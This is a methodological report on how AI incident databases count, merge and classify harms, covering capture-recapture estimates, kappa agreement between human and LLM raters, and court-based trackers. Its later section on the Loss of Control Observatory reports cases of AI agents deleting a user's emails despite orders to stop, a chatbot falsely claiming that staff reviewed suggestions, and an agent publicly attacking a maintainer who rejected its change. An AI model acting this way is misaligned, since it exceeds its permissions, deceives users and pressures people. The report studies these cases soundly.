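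Nobody in this dispute denies that small incidents are missing more often than large ones. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that the logs contained 15,000 civilian deaths that the project had not previously recorded, most of them in incidents that killed one to three people.

The database itself also contains a sign of this. In the months for which Ball and Price had full information, incidents with one victim had an average of 2.8 sources, while those with 15 or more had 12.5. If many events of one kind have only a single source, others like them probably have none. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' trial, Banks, Ruddle and colleagues similarly found 18% of potential deaths through only one article (*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16*). AI trackers could also count the sources for each incident, but low counts wouldn't show how many events are missing,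 because journalists follow each other's stories and the sources are not independent.

### Applying the method to AIID, AIAAIC and AIM

Researchers have combined the three main AI incident databases several times, usually to study the incidents on record rather than to estimate how many are missing. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries to classify how organisations responded to incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* studied incidents involving children, drawing 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These figures add up to 1,331, the total after the researchers removed duplicates, so each incident is counted under only one database. The figures do not show how many incidents the databases shared, which capture-recapture requires.

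Allmendinger and colleagues' merged list gives a partial measure of overlap. It had 6,129 incidents that were only in AIM and 2,872 that were in AIID, AIAAIC or both, some of which were also in AIM. Two invented overlaps show how much the estimated total depends on how many were also in AIM. If 2,000 were, the simple formula would give a total of about 11,700 incidents. If only 500 were, it would give about 38,000.

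Even knowing the exact overlap between the databases would not give a reliable total. Their shared reliance on news would push the estimate down, while AIM's duplicate and mistaken entries and missed matches between the databases would push it up. Matches can be missed because AI incidents often have no named victim or exact date, and two databases may describe the same event using different articles. Since these errors work in opposite directions, it would be hard to tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

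An estimate made from two news-based lists can be far too low. Mengesha and colleagues counted three chatbot self-harm cases in AIM and six in AIID. The simple formula would give a total of nine if two cases were on both lists, and Chapman's formula would give 27 if none were. Both totals are far below the 4 million conversations that the researchers estimated from other evidence. Capture-recapture can at best estimate the number of events that had some chance of reaching the news, and almost none of these conversations did.

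The police comparison worked better because death certificates exist whether or not journalists report the deaths. For AI, researchers could compare the mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles with AIID's entries on crashes, matching them by date, place and company. Medical scribes have no such register, but a hospital could check a random sample of notes against recordings of the appointments. Either comparison would measure coverage for only one kind of incident, and the results for suicides and accidents during arrests suggest that the figure shouldn't be applied to other kinds.

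### The recorded count as a lower bound

Without a suitable second list, a database can still show the minimum number of events. Mengesha and colleagues call the recorded number a "hard lower bound" on the true amount of harm. That holds only if every entry is genuine, fits the question and appears once. A reader who did not check AIM's entries on chatbots and self-harm would have reported "at least 77 cases" instead of three.

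Besides the six individual cases, AIID's entries on the same topic included three reports of safety tests, in which testers had drawn harmful answers from a chatbot, and three general accounts, one of them about a warning from the American Psychological Association. Mengesha and colleagues used an LLM to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described, and the total came to between 10,014 and 110,025. Even the lower figure must come almost entirely from estimates rather than documented cases. The entries firmly support only a count of at least six reported cases, and these are allegations that may be untrue.

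Combining lists can raise the minimum number of known events, even if the lists are not independent. The Counted and the official statistics together contained 1,122 police killings in 2015, and that figure depends only on correct entries and correct matching. Merging AIM's three chatbot cases with AIID's six would give a minimum of six to nine, depending on how many cases appear on both lists.

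## Checking, merging and classifying reports

Editors or software check whether each new report belongs in the database and whether it describes an event already listed, and they assign it to categories. Whether the recorded count works as a minimum depends on how they handle these steps.

### What AIID's editors check

AIID's editors record allegations without ruling on them, so entries that look alike in a list can have very different evidence behind them.

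The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts three entries about false citations as one incident each, although the evidence of AI involvement differs between them. According to AIID, a US appeals court sanctioned a lawyer in Incident 1577 for ChatGPT errors that the court itself had identified, while another appeals court in Incident 1571 considered it only probable that unlicensed brief writers had used generative AI. Incident 1563 concerns a report by the consultancy KPMG. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources, but AIID's editors state that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

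AIID is probably very precise as a list of published allegations, because anyone can open the linked source and see the allegation. It is less precise as a list of harms that AI caused, but nobody knows how much less.

In an early review of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, independently classified each incident, and colleagues checked their work. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 41 incidents in which AI caused harm, 15 near misses, and 44 in which the annotators could not tell. If a reader wants only cases of actual harm, the precision of this set is between 41% and 85%, depending on how many of the 44 unclear cases involved harm. If near misses count too, it is between 56% and 100%. Even these ranges assume that the annotators, who worked from public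 reports, were right about the clear cases.

More research would not settle every unclear case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that blaming an AI system means claiming the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Some evidence is also permanently unavailable. For example, a company may never have logged what its system did, or someone may have destroyed the logs. The paper concludes that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

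One remedy is to record the uncertainty, as a second classification scheme on AIID's website does. The scheme covers the technical causes of failures. It separates known causes from potential ones and stores the annotator's reasons and supporting passages. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents. For the rest, readers have to judge the evidence from the description and the linked reports.

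If AIID waited for a court or regulator to confirm each allegation, it would lose most of its entries and record new kinds of failure years late. Its current, looser standard suits readers who want to know what could go wrong with a product, but it is much less suitable for counting harms.

### Events without clear boundaries

Editors may not know when an incident happened or how many incidents there were, even when nobody disputes the facts. Paeth and colleagues, who include several AIID editors, describe this as a recurring problem in their work.

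Their main example of unclear dates is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because the accusations left families in severe financial trouble and many children went into foster care. AIID has one entry for the scandal, although an editor could justify a separate entry for every family. An analyst who plots incidents by year has to assign the whole scandal to a single year.

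Other harms are nearly identical to each other. A translation program can make the same sexist error for thousands of users, and one model of car can crash repeatedly in similar ways. News reports and official investigations often group such crashes without enough detail to tell them apart. AIID therefore has a single number, Incident 711, for a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, while a pile-up involving another Tesla has its own number. AIID's managers have proposed listing repeat cases as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, type of harm and AI system.

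Paeth and colleagues consider harms to society as a whole perhaps the most difficult incidents to compare with others. In Incident 348, for example, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly injured, and counting the incident as a harm depends on the view that polarised politics is harmful in itself. AIID's editors still include such cases.

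The number of incidents in a database therefore depends partly on editorial decisions. This matters little if the editors apply the same rules throughout, but AIID's editors have revised their guidelines over the years as new technologies and harms appeared.

### How one event becomes several AIM entries

At AIM, software makes the decisions that AIID leaves to editors. Each day it takes in clusters of news articles about events from the previous one to four days. According to the OECD, the pipeline then works as follows:

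1. A small LLM discards clusters that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The LLMs classify each article in a cluster separately. If most of the articles get a different label from the cluster, the cluster takes their label.
3. Another LLM writes a title and summary from three articles, which the software picks from the highest-ranked news outlets.
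4. The software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and an LLM decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, AIM gets a new entry.

In principle, the last step could still catch articles outside AIM's four-day window, but their summaries may not look alike. If a teenager dies in March, the parents sue a chatbot company in September and a judge rules the next May, an LLM could easily treat the death, the lawsuit and the ruling as three events. The pipeline also writes each summary when it creates the entry, so the summary may never include later corrections in the press.

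The clearest measurement of the result comes from Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot self-harm cases, which reduced AIM's 77 entries for 2025 to three cases and its eight entries for 2024 to one. One of the 2025 cases involved two instances of harm, so even after cleaning, the number of cases did not equal the number of harms.

The fall from 77 to three includes both duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern), which the researchers did not count separately, so it is not a duplication rate. The topic is also especially prone to both. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide lasted for months and prompted many general articles about the danger, whereas a minor robot accident might get one day of coverage and a single entry.

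AIM's rules allow some composite stories, since the OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events" as well as a single one. For example, the OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) is an AIM entry about American lawyers and litigants in general, whose use of AI tools had led to false citations in several cases. The entry is a reasonable summary of a problem, but someone counting sanctioned lawyers cannot tell how many people it covers or whether they also have their own entries.

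### Measuring agreement with kappa

Once a report is found to describe a distinct incident, the tracker's staff or software classify it, for example by the type and severity of the harm. Researchers usually have no list of correct classifications to compare these with, so they have two people classify the same reports and measure how often the two agree.

The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. Two people who answer "no" to nearly every question will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Kappa corrects for this:

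kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative score means less agreement than chance. In the invented example below, two editors read two batches of 100 news reports and decide whether each report describes an AI incident.

| | Batch with many incidents | Batch with few incidents |
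|---|---|---|
| Both editors answer yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both answer no | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the batch with few incidents, each editor answers yes to 15 reports and no to 85. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say yes 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would say no 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree 74.5% of the time. Their actual agreement of 80% is only slightly higher. On a common scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

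Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if both editors believe the same mistaken articles, they can reach a kappa of 1 even though both are wrong.

### How well human and LLM classifiers agree

Mengesha and colleagues asked people and an LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same two questions about AIID incidents. Three people judged whether incidents involved injury or damage by autonomous vehicles, and four judged whether incidents involved chatbots and self-harm.

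| Topic | Average kappa between two people | Average kappa between the LLM and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On average, the LLM agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, but this didn't hold for every question. On autonomous vehicles, for example, people agreed well about whether the harmful event had occurred (0.80), but the LLM agreed with them much less (0.51). One of the four comparisons behind the LLM's average of 0.81 was a perfect match, which made the researchers suspect that the rater had seen the LLM's answers. Without that comparison, the average would be about 0.75. The researchers call the test a sanity check because it used one model, one run and very few raters.

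By default, the LLM also received only AIID's title, short description and the names of the alleged parties, not the original articles. It could therefore classify what the editors had written but had no way to detect errors in it.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested LLMs in a 2026 pilot because its tracker relies on them to classify every incident. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID reports on ten incidents and classified each incident in five ways, including the severity of ten kinds of harm and the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. They discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus classification. The researchers then compared the classifications from eight LLMs with that consensus.

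For severity and risk level, the pilot used a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Here, a gap of three levels counted nine times as much as a gap of one. The two experts scored only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on risk level. The effect in the table of news reports may explain part of the low severity score. Most kinds of harm don't occur in any given incident, so the reviewers probably gave the lowest rating most of the time, which makes chance agreement high. Still, such low agreement on severity between two experts with the same instructions is a reason to be cautious about charts of "severe" AI incidents.

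Several LLMs matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, the cause of the incident and the broad area of risk. They did much worse on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight had negative scores. The researchers asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five classifications.

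The LLM is probably less accurate than this result suggests, because the researchers refined the instructions using the same ten incidents they tested them on. They acknowledge this and plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later tests. The sample is also so small that, for classifications with one answer per incident, changing a single answer moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points.

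The other reason is that the comparison sets an easy target. Suppose two experts agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by each giving way on two. Each expert then agrees with the consensus on eight. An LLM that matches the consensus on six would reach the "human level", because the experts agreed with each other on six, but it would still do worse than either expert.

The pilot also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so 69% of the time. A tracker that uses an inconsistent model could report a change in the mix of incidents just because someone ran the software again. Even a consistent model can repeat the same mistake every time. MIT researchers caution on the tracker's website that some misclassified incidents probably remain and that the quality of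 the underlying AIID reports varies.

### Accuracy and voting in citizen science

In *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) reviewed comparisons between volunteers and experts and concluded that volunteers can produce data as accurate as professionals' data, or more accurate. Successful projects train and test their volunteers, have experts check some answers, or ask several people to do the same task.

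*The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data* (Aceves-Bueno et al., 2017) was less favourable. It collected numerical comparisons between volunteers and professionals, and only 51% to 62% of these comparisons met its minimum standards, depending on the statistical measure. Its results cover how a wide range of projects performed, so they are compatible with the first review's account of what good projects can achieve. Together, the reviews suggest that a project's design matters more than whether its workers are paid.

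Snapshot Serengeti is among the best-tested projects. Automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park take pictures of passing animals, and volunteers identify the species on a website. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) examined 1.51 million images that more than 28,000 volunteers had classified. On average, 27 people saw each image, and their most common answer was accepted. It matched the experts' answer on 98% of 3,829 test images. With five volunteers per image, about 90% of the answers would have been correct. Errors were more common for rare species.

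Voting works because raters who make different mistakes tend to outvote each other's errors. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. All five are right 33% of the time, exactly four 41% of the time and exactly three 20% of the time, so the majority is right 94% of the time. The table shows how that figure changes under different assumptions.

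| Five raters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each is right 80% of the time, independently | 94% |
| All repeat one article, which is right 80% of the time | 80% |
| All read an article that misleads everyone 10% of the time, and otherwise judge independently with 80% accuracy | 85% |
| Each is right only 40% of the time, independently | 32% |

With a 10% risk that the article is misleading, more raters would barely help. Even a thousand could not raise the figure above 90%, because they would all be wrong whenever the article was misleading. The last row shows that voting makes the results worse if most people get a question wrong, which may happen with animals that few volunteers have seen.

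AI incident reports are closer to the rows with a shared article. A Serengeti volunteer looks at a photograph of the animal, but an AIID editor or an LLM usually reads a journalist's account of an event. If the journalist wrongly blamed an AI system, extra raters will confirm the error. AIM's rule of giving each cluster the most common label among its articles has the same limitation, because ten newspapers may print one news agency's story and the same LLMs then read all ten copies.

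The Serengeti researchers also found that images were more likely to be misclassified when volunteers' votes were divided, so experts could concentrate on those. AI trackers could likewise send disputed incidents to a senior editor. This would help with ambiguous reports, but not with a false report that is clear and convincing.

### Trackers built on court decisions

Some trackers avoid part of this problem by using primary documents instead of news. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about material that generative AI invented, typically citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, includes a decision if the court explicitly found or implied that a party had relied on such material. An accusation by the other side normally isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions at his discretion.

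The database grew from 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 1,545 in early June 2026 (blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Court decisions are easier to check and merge than news reports. Each has a date, a court and named parties, so duplicates are easy to find. Judges can order lawyers to explain themselves, which volunteer editors cannot do. Anyone who doubts an entry can read the decision.

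However, a court decision is much better evidence that a citation is false than that AI invented it. A judge can search for a case and establish that it doesn't exist, but the false citation itself doesn't prove where it came from. Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "Implied" in many of the entries. In one of them, a bankruptcy court could not find a cited case and said it might be an AI hallucination.

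An analysis published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society used Charlotin's data to study 114 US cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors suspected or shown to come from AI. Most of the cases did not identify the tool, and half of those that did involved a version of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT invents more citations than its competitors, because it was also the best-known product and lawyers who used another tool may have been less willing to name it.

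Courts often don't need to determine whether AI produced false citations before punishing a lawyer for them, because lawyers have a duty to check citations whatever their origin. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, the opposing party asserted that AI had produced the many false or inaccurate citations in a brief. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

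This gap led to an error in another tracker, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which a brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations had come from.

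The company Axis Intelligence nonetheless included the case among the 48 supposedly documented incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. Its entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but listed generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin, so the case should not have been included.

Axis says it screens documents with both a text-matching rule and an AI check, which must produce an exact quotation from the document. Editors can also add entries themselves. The news site newswire.nz, which found the error and produced the article that Newsroom America carried, could not establish whether this entry came from the screening process or an editor. Requiring an exact quotation prevents an LLM from inventing evidence, but it doesn't test whether the quotation supports the category. For example,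 a sentence in which a lawyer denies using AI would meet the requirement.

AI may have played a part despite the lawyer's denial, but the entry is still an error of precision because Axis presented the case as documented when it was not. Under AIID's standard, inclusion would depend on whether a published source had alleged that AI was involved. Under Charlotin's, it would depend on whether he thought the court had implied AI use, or whether he chose to make an exception.

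The mistake was found within three days because the court's opinion was public and anyone could compare it with the entry. If a newspaper wrongly blames a chatbot for something a person did, the evidence needed to correct the entry may exist only in a company's private logs.

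## Finding AI misbehaviour in public posts

Users sometimes post screenshots of AI conversations that went wrong, making public part of what a company's logs would contain. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches the social network X for these posts. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds the Observatory, which still counts as an independent tracker because the institute is not a regulator.

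The Observatory looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not want. *Scheming in the wild*, the study in which Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs describe the prototype, also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only unwanted. In one case, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. In another, a chatbot told a user for months that staff were reviewing the user's suggestions, although it had no access to any such review.

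### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and reduced them in four stages.

| Stage | What remains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts that mention AI, contain a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 |
| Screening | Posts that a cheap LLM considers possibly relevant | 183,420 |
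| Scoring | Posts that a stronger LLM scores at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Merging | Separate incidents | 698 |

The search used over 1,000 terms, including variations on common words such as "lie", "plan" and "problem". The screening LLM had instructions to keep doubtful posts, but it still removed 94.6% of the posts it screened. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the strength of the evidence.

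On the scoring scale, a 1 is for ordinary errors, such as a chatbot getting a fact wrong. A 4 means the behaviour is unusual but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation remains plausible. A 5 requires a clear transcript or screenshot in the post, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than innocent ones. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. A 7 should concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 is for unambiguous and serious cases. If two scores seemed plausible, the LLM had to choose the lower one.

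Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum qualifying score of 5, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Requiring a 6 would have reduced the total to 182. The total therefore depends heavily on how the LLM separates a 4 from a 5, which is largely a judgement about how plausible an innocent explanation is.

To merge duplicates, software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then combined groups that concerned the same product and type of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least loosely similar. The case of the deleted emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts and more than half of the 197 duplicates.

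The researchers then reviewed every group of three or more posts, and they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this review. The review separated six users' reports of Claude deleting data, which the software had wrongly combined. But it also seems to have wrongly split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. According to the study's descriptions, two of these posts were about the deletion of one database, two were about the loss of one codebase, and the other was a round-up of failures by several tools. The database deletion also appears to be a case that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors barely affect the total of 698, but they show that the monthly counts depend on when people posted, which may be long after the event.

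### The test on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.70. The experts discussed any post where their ratings differed by more than two points, and the researchers then averaged each post's two ratings to get a consensus score. Nine LLMs scored the same posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a kappa of 0.77 against the consensus, and its scores varied least between runs.

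This is decent evidence that the LLM ranks posts much as experts do. But the 0.77 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same posts to choose the best of nine models and to measure its performance. It is also easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual, as in the MIT pilot. The researchers don't report checking whether Claude scores posts about Claude the same way as posts about its competitors.

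A larger problem is that the researchers picked the 52 posts by hand to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant posts. Genuine cases were probably common in the test, but they are rare in the real stream, where only one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. When genuine cases are that rare, even a tiny error rate can mean that a large share of the flagged posts are false positives (the base-rate problem).

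If the LLM wrongly gave 0.2% of the roughly 182,500 irrelevant posts a score of 5 or more, those errors would account for 365 of the 895. The table shows the result for three possible error rates.

| Irrelevant posts wrongly passed | False posts among the 895 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 91 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 80% |
| 0.2% | 365 | 59% |

A test on 52 posts is too small to distinguish these rates. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant, a model with an error rate of 0.2% would have had a 90% chance of making no mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, the researchers would have needed to test the model on about 1,500 irrelevant posts and find no mistakes.

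An easier way to measure precision would be to have experts read a random sample of the 895 posts. If they rejected 20 out of 100, precision would be about 80%. The researchers read incidents with high scores and spot-checked the merging, but they don't report checking such a random sample. They also don't know how many genuine cases the two LLMs rejected, and the cautious scoring instructions probably led to some misses.

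### The fivefold rise

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI misbehaviour cannot explain the whole increase.

A constant error rate cannot explain the increase either. At 0.2%, the LLM would have passed about 62 false posts in the first period and 107 in the last. These would make up nearly all of the first period's incidents but only a third of the last period's, so genuine cases would have risen by much more than 4.9-fold. But the error rate could have changed. For example, if people began to post more screenshots of agents at work, the LLM may have mistaken ordinary software failures for misbehaviour more often.

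The researchers offer several explanations for the rise: more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to misbehave, and changes in what people report. Developers released many new agent products during the study, including the open-source framework OpenClaw in November 2025. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent with access to someone's files can delete them. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could rise fivefold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. The researchers found that the rise was too large to be chance and persisted after adjusting for the number of posts, but they had no data on how much people used agents.

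Later figures suggest that the rise did not continue steadily. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), summarising findings that the Observatory shared with *The Guardian*, reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. But the study had already counted 319 in the 32 days up to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count had fallen well below its February and March level by June, then rose again in July. If the 47% monthly growth that the study estimated had continued, July would have had nearly 2,000 incidents.

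The News International also reports more than 1,600 incidents "in 2026", although this figure may include the last months of 2025. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, but the researchers said a growing proportion showed more severe signs of deception. They cautioned that posts on X give only a partial picture.

### How the count compares with other lists

*Scheming in the wild* reports that AIID contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, but does not give a number. The finding is plausible because AIID relies on news. Atherton reported 148 incidents for AIID between May and July 2026. These cover all subjects, yet they amount to only about half of what the Observatory recorded in July alone.

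Part of this gap comes from differing definitions rather than missed events. An agent that falsely claims to have saved a file has misled its user, but AIID's editors might not consider this a harm or near harm. The 698 incidents are therefore not a fair test of AIID's coverage, but they show that a reader interested in scheming would learn little from AIID.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 695 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC in which an agent's failure arose from its interaction with people. The total is close to the Observatory's 698 only by coincidence, because this list does not require any sign of scheming. Its compilers checked 950 candidates against the original reports and rejected 255, or 27%. The Observatory's posts had no comparable check, and a similar rejection rate would remove about 190 of its incidents.

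*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events from 2022 to 2026 and separates actual harm from demonstrations by researchers. In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI took an action, and 81 of these (24%) involved actual harm. The compilers warn that this share describes their collection, not the risk of using an agent. A much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, and 25 cases involve both.

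The OECD's monitor, AIM, has a single entry for the Observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents. In OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an LLM classified the news story about them as one incident. Its explanation describes the harms as "direct and significant", although most of the Observatory's incidents caused no significant harm. Trackers can therefore differ widely in how they count the same events and describe their severity.

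### Scheming or malfunction

In an opinion piece for the Indian website Sify, Satyen K. Bordoloi objects to the word "scheming" because it implies human-like intentions. Bordoloi argues that an agent that deletes files may have misunderstood an instruction, lost track of the context or had unclear permissions.

The researchers accept much of this. They call the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", and they say that the more severe harms in their data, such as deleted databases, are hard to attribute to deliberate deception. The cause matters to a government that wants to know whether AI systems are becoming harder to control, because better software permissions could prevent many accidental deletions but might not stop a system that actively looked for ways around them.

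Confessions by AI systems are particularly weak evidence. In several of the study's examples, an AI system admitted wrongdoing after a user confronted it. One agent agreed that a "control bias" had led it to recommend a technical design that kept it at the centre. Chatbots often go along with what a user suggests, so such an admission reveals little about why the system made the recommendation. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning some models write out before they answer may not reflect what produced the answer.

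Bordoloi is less convincing on the statistics. He divides 698 incidents by about 180,000 reports to get 0.39%, and concludes that AI systems show no scheming 99.61% of the time. But those reports are posts that an LLM had flagged as possibly relevant, not a sample of ordinary AI use, so the result is not a rate of misbehaviour. He is right that a random sample of conversations would be a better way to measure that rate, but the 100 users he suggests are far too few. If the behaviour occurred in one in 10,000 conversations and each user had 50 conversations, the sample would probably contain no cases.

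Laboratory research on scheming has faced related criticism. In *Lessons from a chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. The Observatory avoids one weakness of the laboratory work, because its cases come mostly from everyday use rather than situations researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. But they are still anecdotes, and the people who posted them chose which to share.

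AI companies could measure misbehaviour more directly. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an earlier proposal, recommended monitoring AI systems in regular use by customers and inside the companies, with privacy protections. Companies can see conversations that nobody posts, and they know the total number of conversations. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relayed a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. The companies may define an episode more broadly than the Observatory does, but the difference in scale suggests that posts on X reveal only a small part of what happens.

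### How investigators verify posts from war zones

Open-source investigators of armed conflicts also start with posts by strangers, but they usually try to verify each one before relying on it. They look for the earliest copy of a photo or video, because people often repost old footage as if it were new. They then work out the location by comparing the buildings, roads and hills in it with satellite images (geolocation). Shadows and weather can help establish the time. Finally, they look for corroboration, such as a second video of the same event from another angle.

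Searching public posts can produce strong evidence. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used photos and videos to trace the missile launcher to a Russian military brigade. Official international investigators named the same brigade in 2018.

A screenshot of a conversation cannot be checked against a map, as a photo of a place can, and anyone can alter the text before taking the screenshot. The scoring instructions try to exclude jokes, advertisements and implausible claims, but a careful fake could still pass. A public link to the conversation on the chatbot's own website is better evidence because the researchers say users cannot alter the text, but the linked conversation may omit standing instructions that the user gave the chatbot elsewhere. The Observatory accepts either a screenshot or a link.

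Verification is much easier when an agent acts in public. The only incident with a score of 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Anyone could read the proposal, the rejection and the blog post, and the maintainer wrote his own account. Bordoloi suggests that the agent's owner may have ordered the attack. The owner later published the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. This counts against Bordoloi's theory but doesn't disprove it, because the instructions came from the owner, whose role was in question.

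Conflict investigators also have shared professional standards. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020, covers investigations that may end up in court. It advises investigators to preserve the original material, record when and how they collected it, and examine the source, the file and the content separately. The Observatory removes usernames before anyone reviews the posts to protect privacy, which makes it harder to judge whether a source is credible. Its researchers investigated the background of only some incidents, but they publish the post numbers for their main examples, so readers can check those posts while they stay online.

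Large numbers of volunteers do not guarantee accuracy if nobody follows such standards. After bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, Reddit users searched photos of the crowd for suspects. Some wrongly identified a missing university student as one of the bombers. His name spread on Twitter, along with a false claim that the police had announced it over their radio. The student had no connection to the attack and was later found dead. A Reddit manager publicly apologised to his family. The thousands of people who repeated the name added no evidence, just as the 112 posts about the deleted emails are not 112 independent confirmations.

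Crowds can do better under controlled conditions. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked members of the public to rate 207 news articles. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. But in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues had ordinary people evaluate 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, and the crowd did not match the professionals. The second study is closer to the Observatory's situation, because new posts about AI misbehaviour often appear before anyone has investigated them.

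The Observatory does not use a crowd to check posts. Its scoring LLM receives only the text and images of a single post, so it never sees corrections in the replies on X, where another programmer may point out, for example, that a supposed deception was a known software bug.

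## Who does the work, and what happens when they leave

The Loss of Control Observatory uses LLMs for most of its sorting. AIID still relies on people to find and review reports, and one person has submitted more reports than everyone else combined.

### One editor's share of the work

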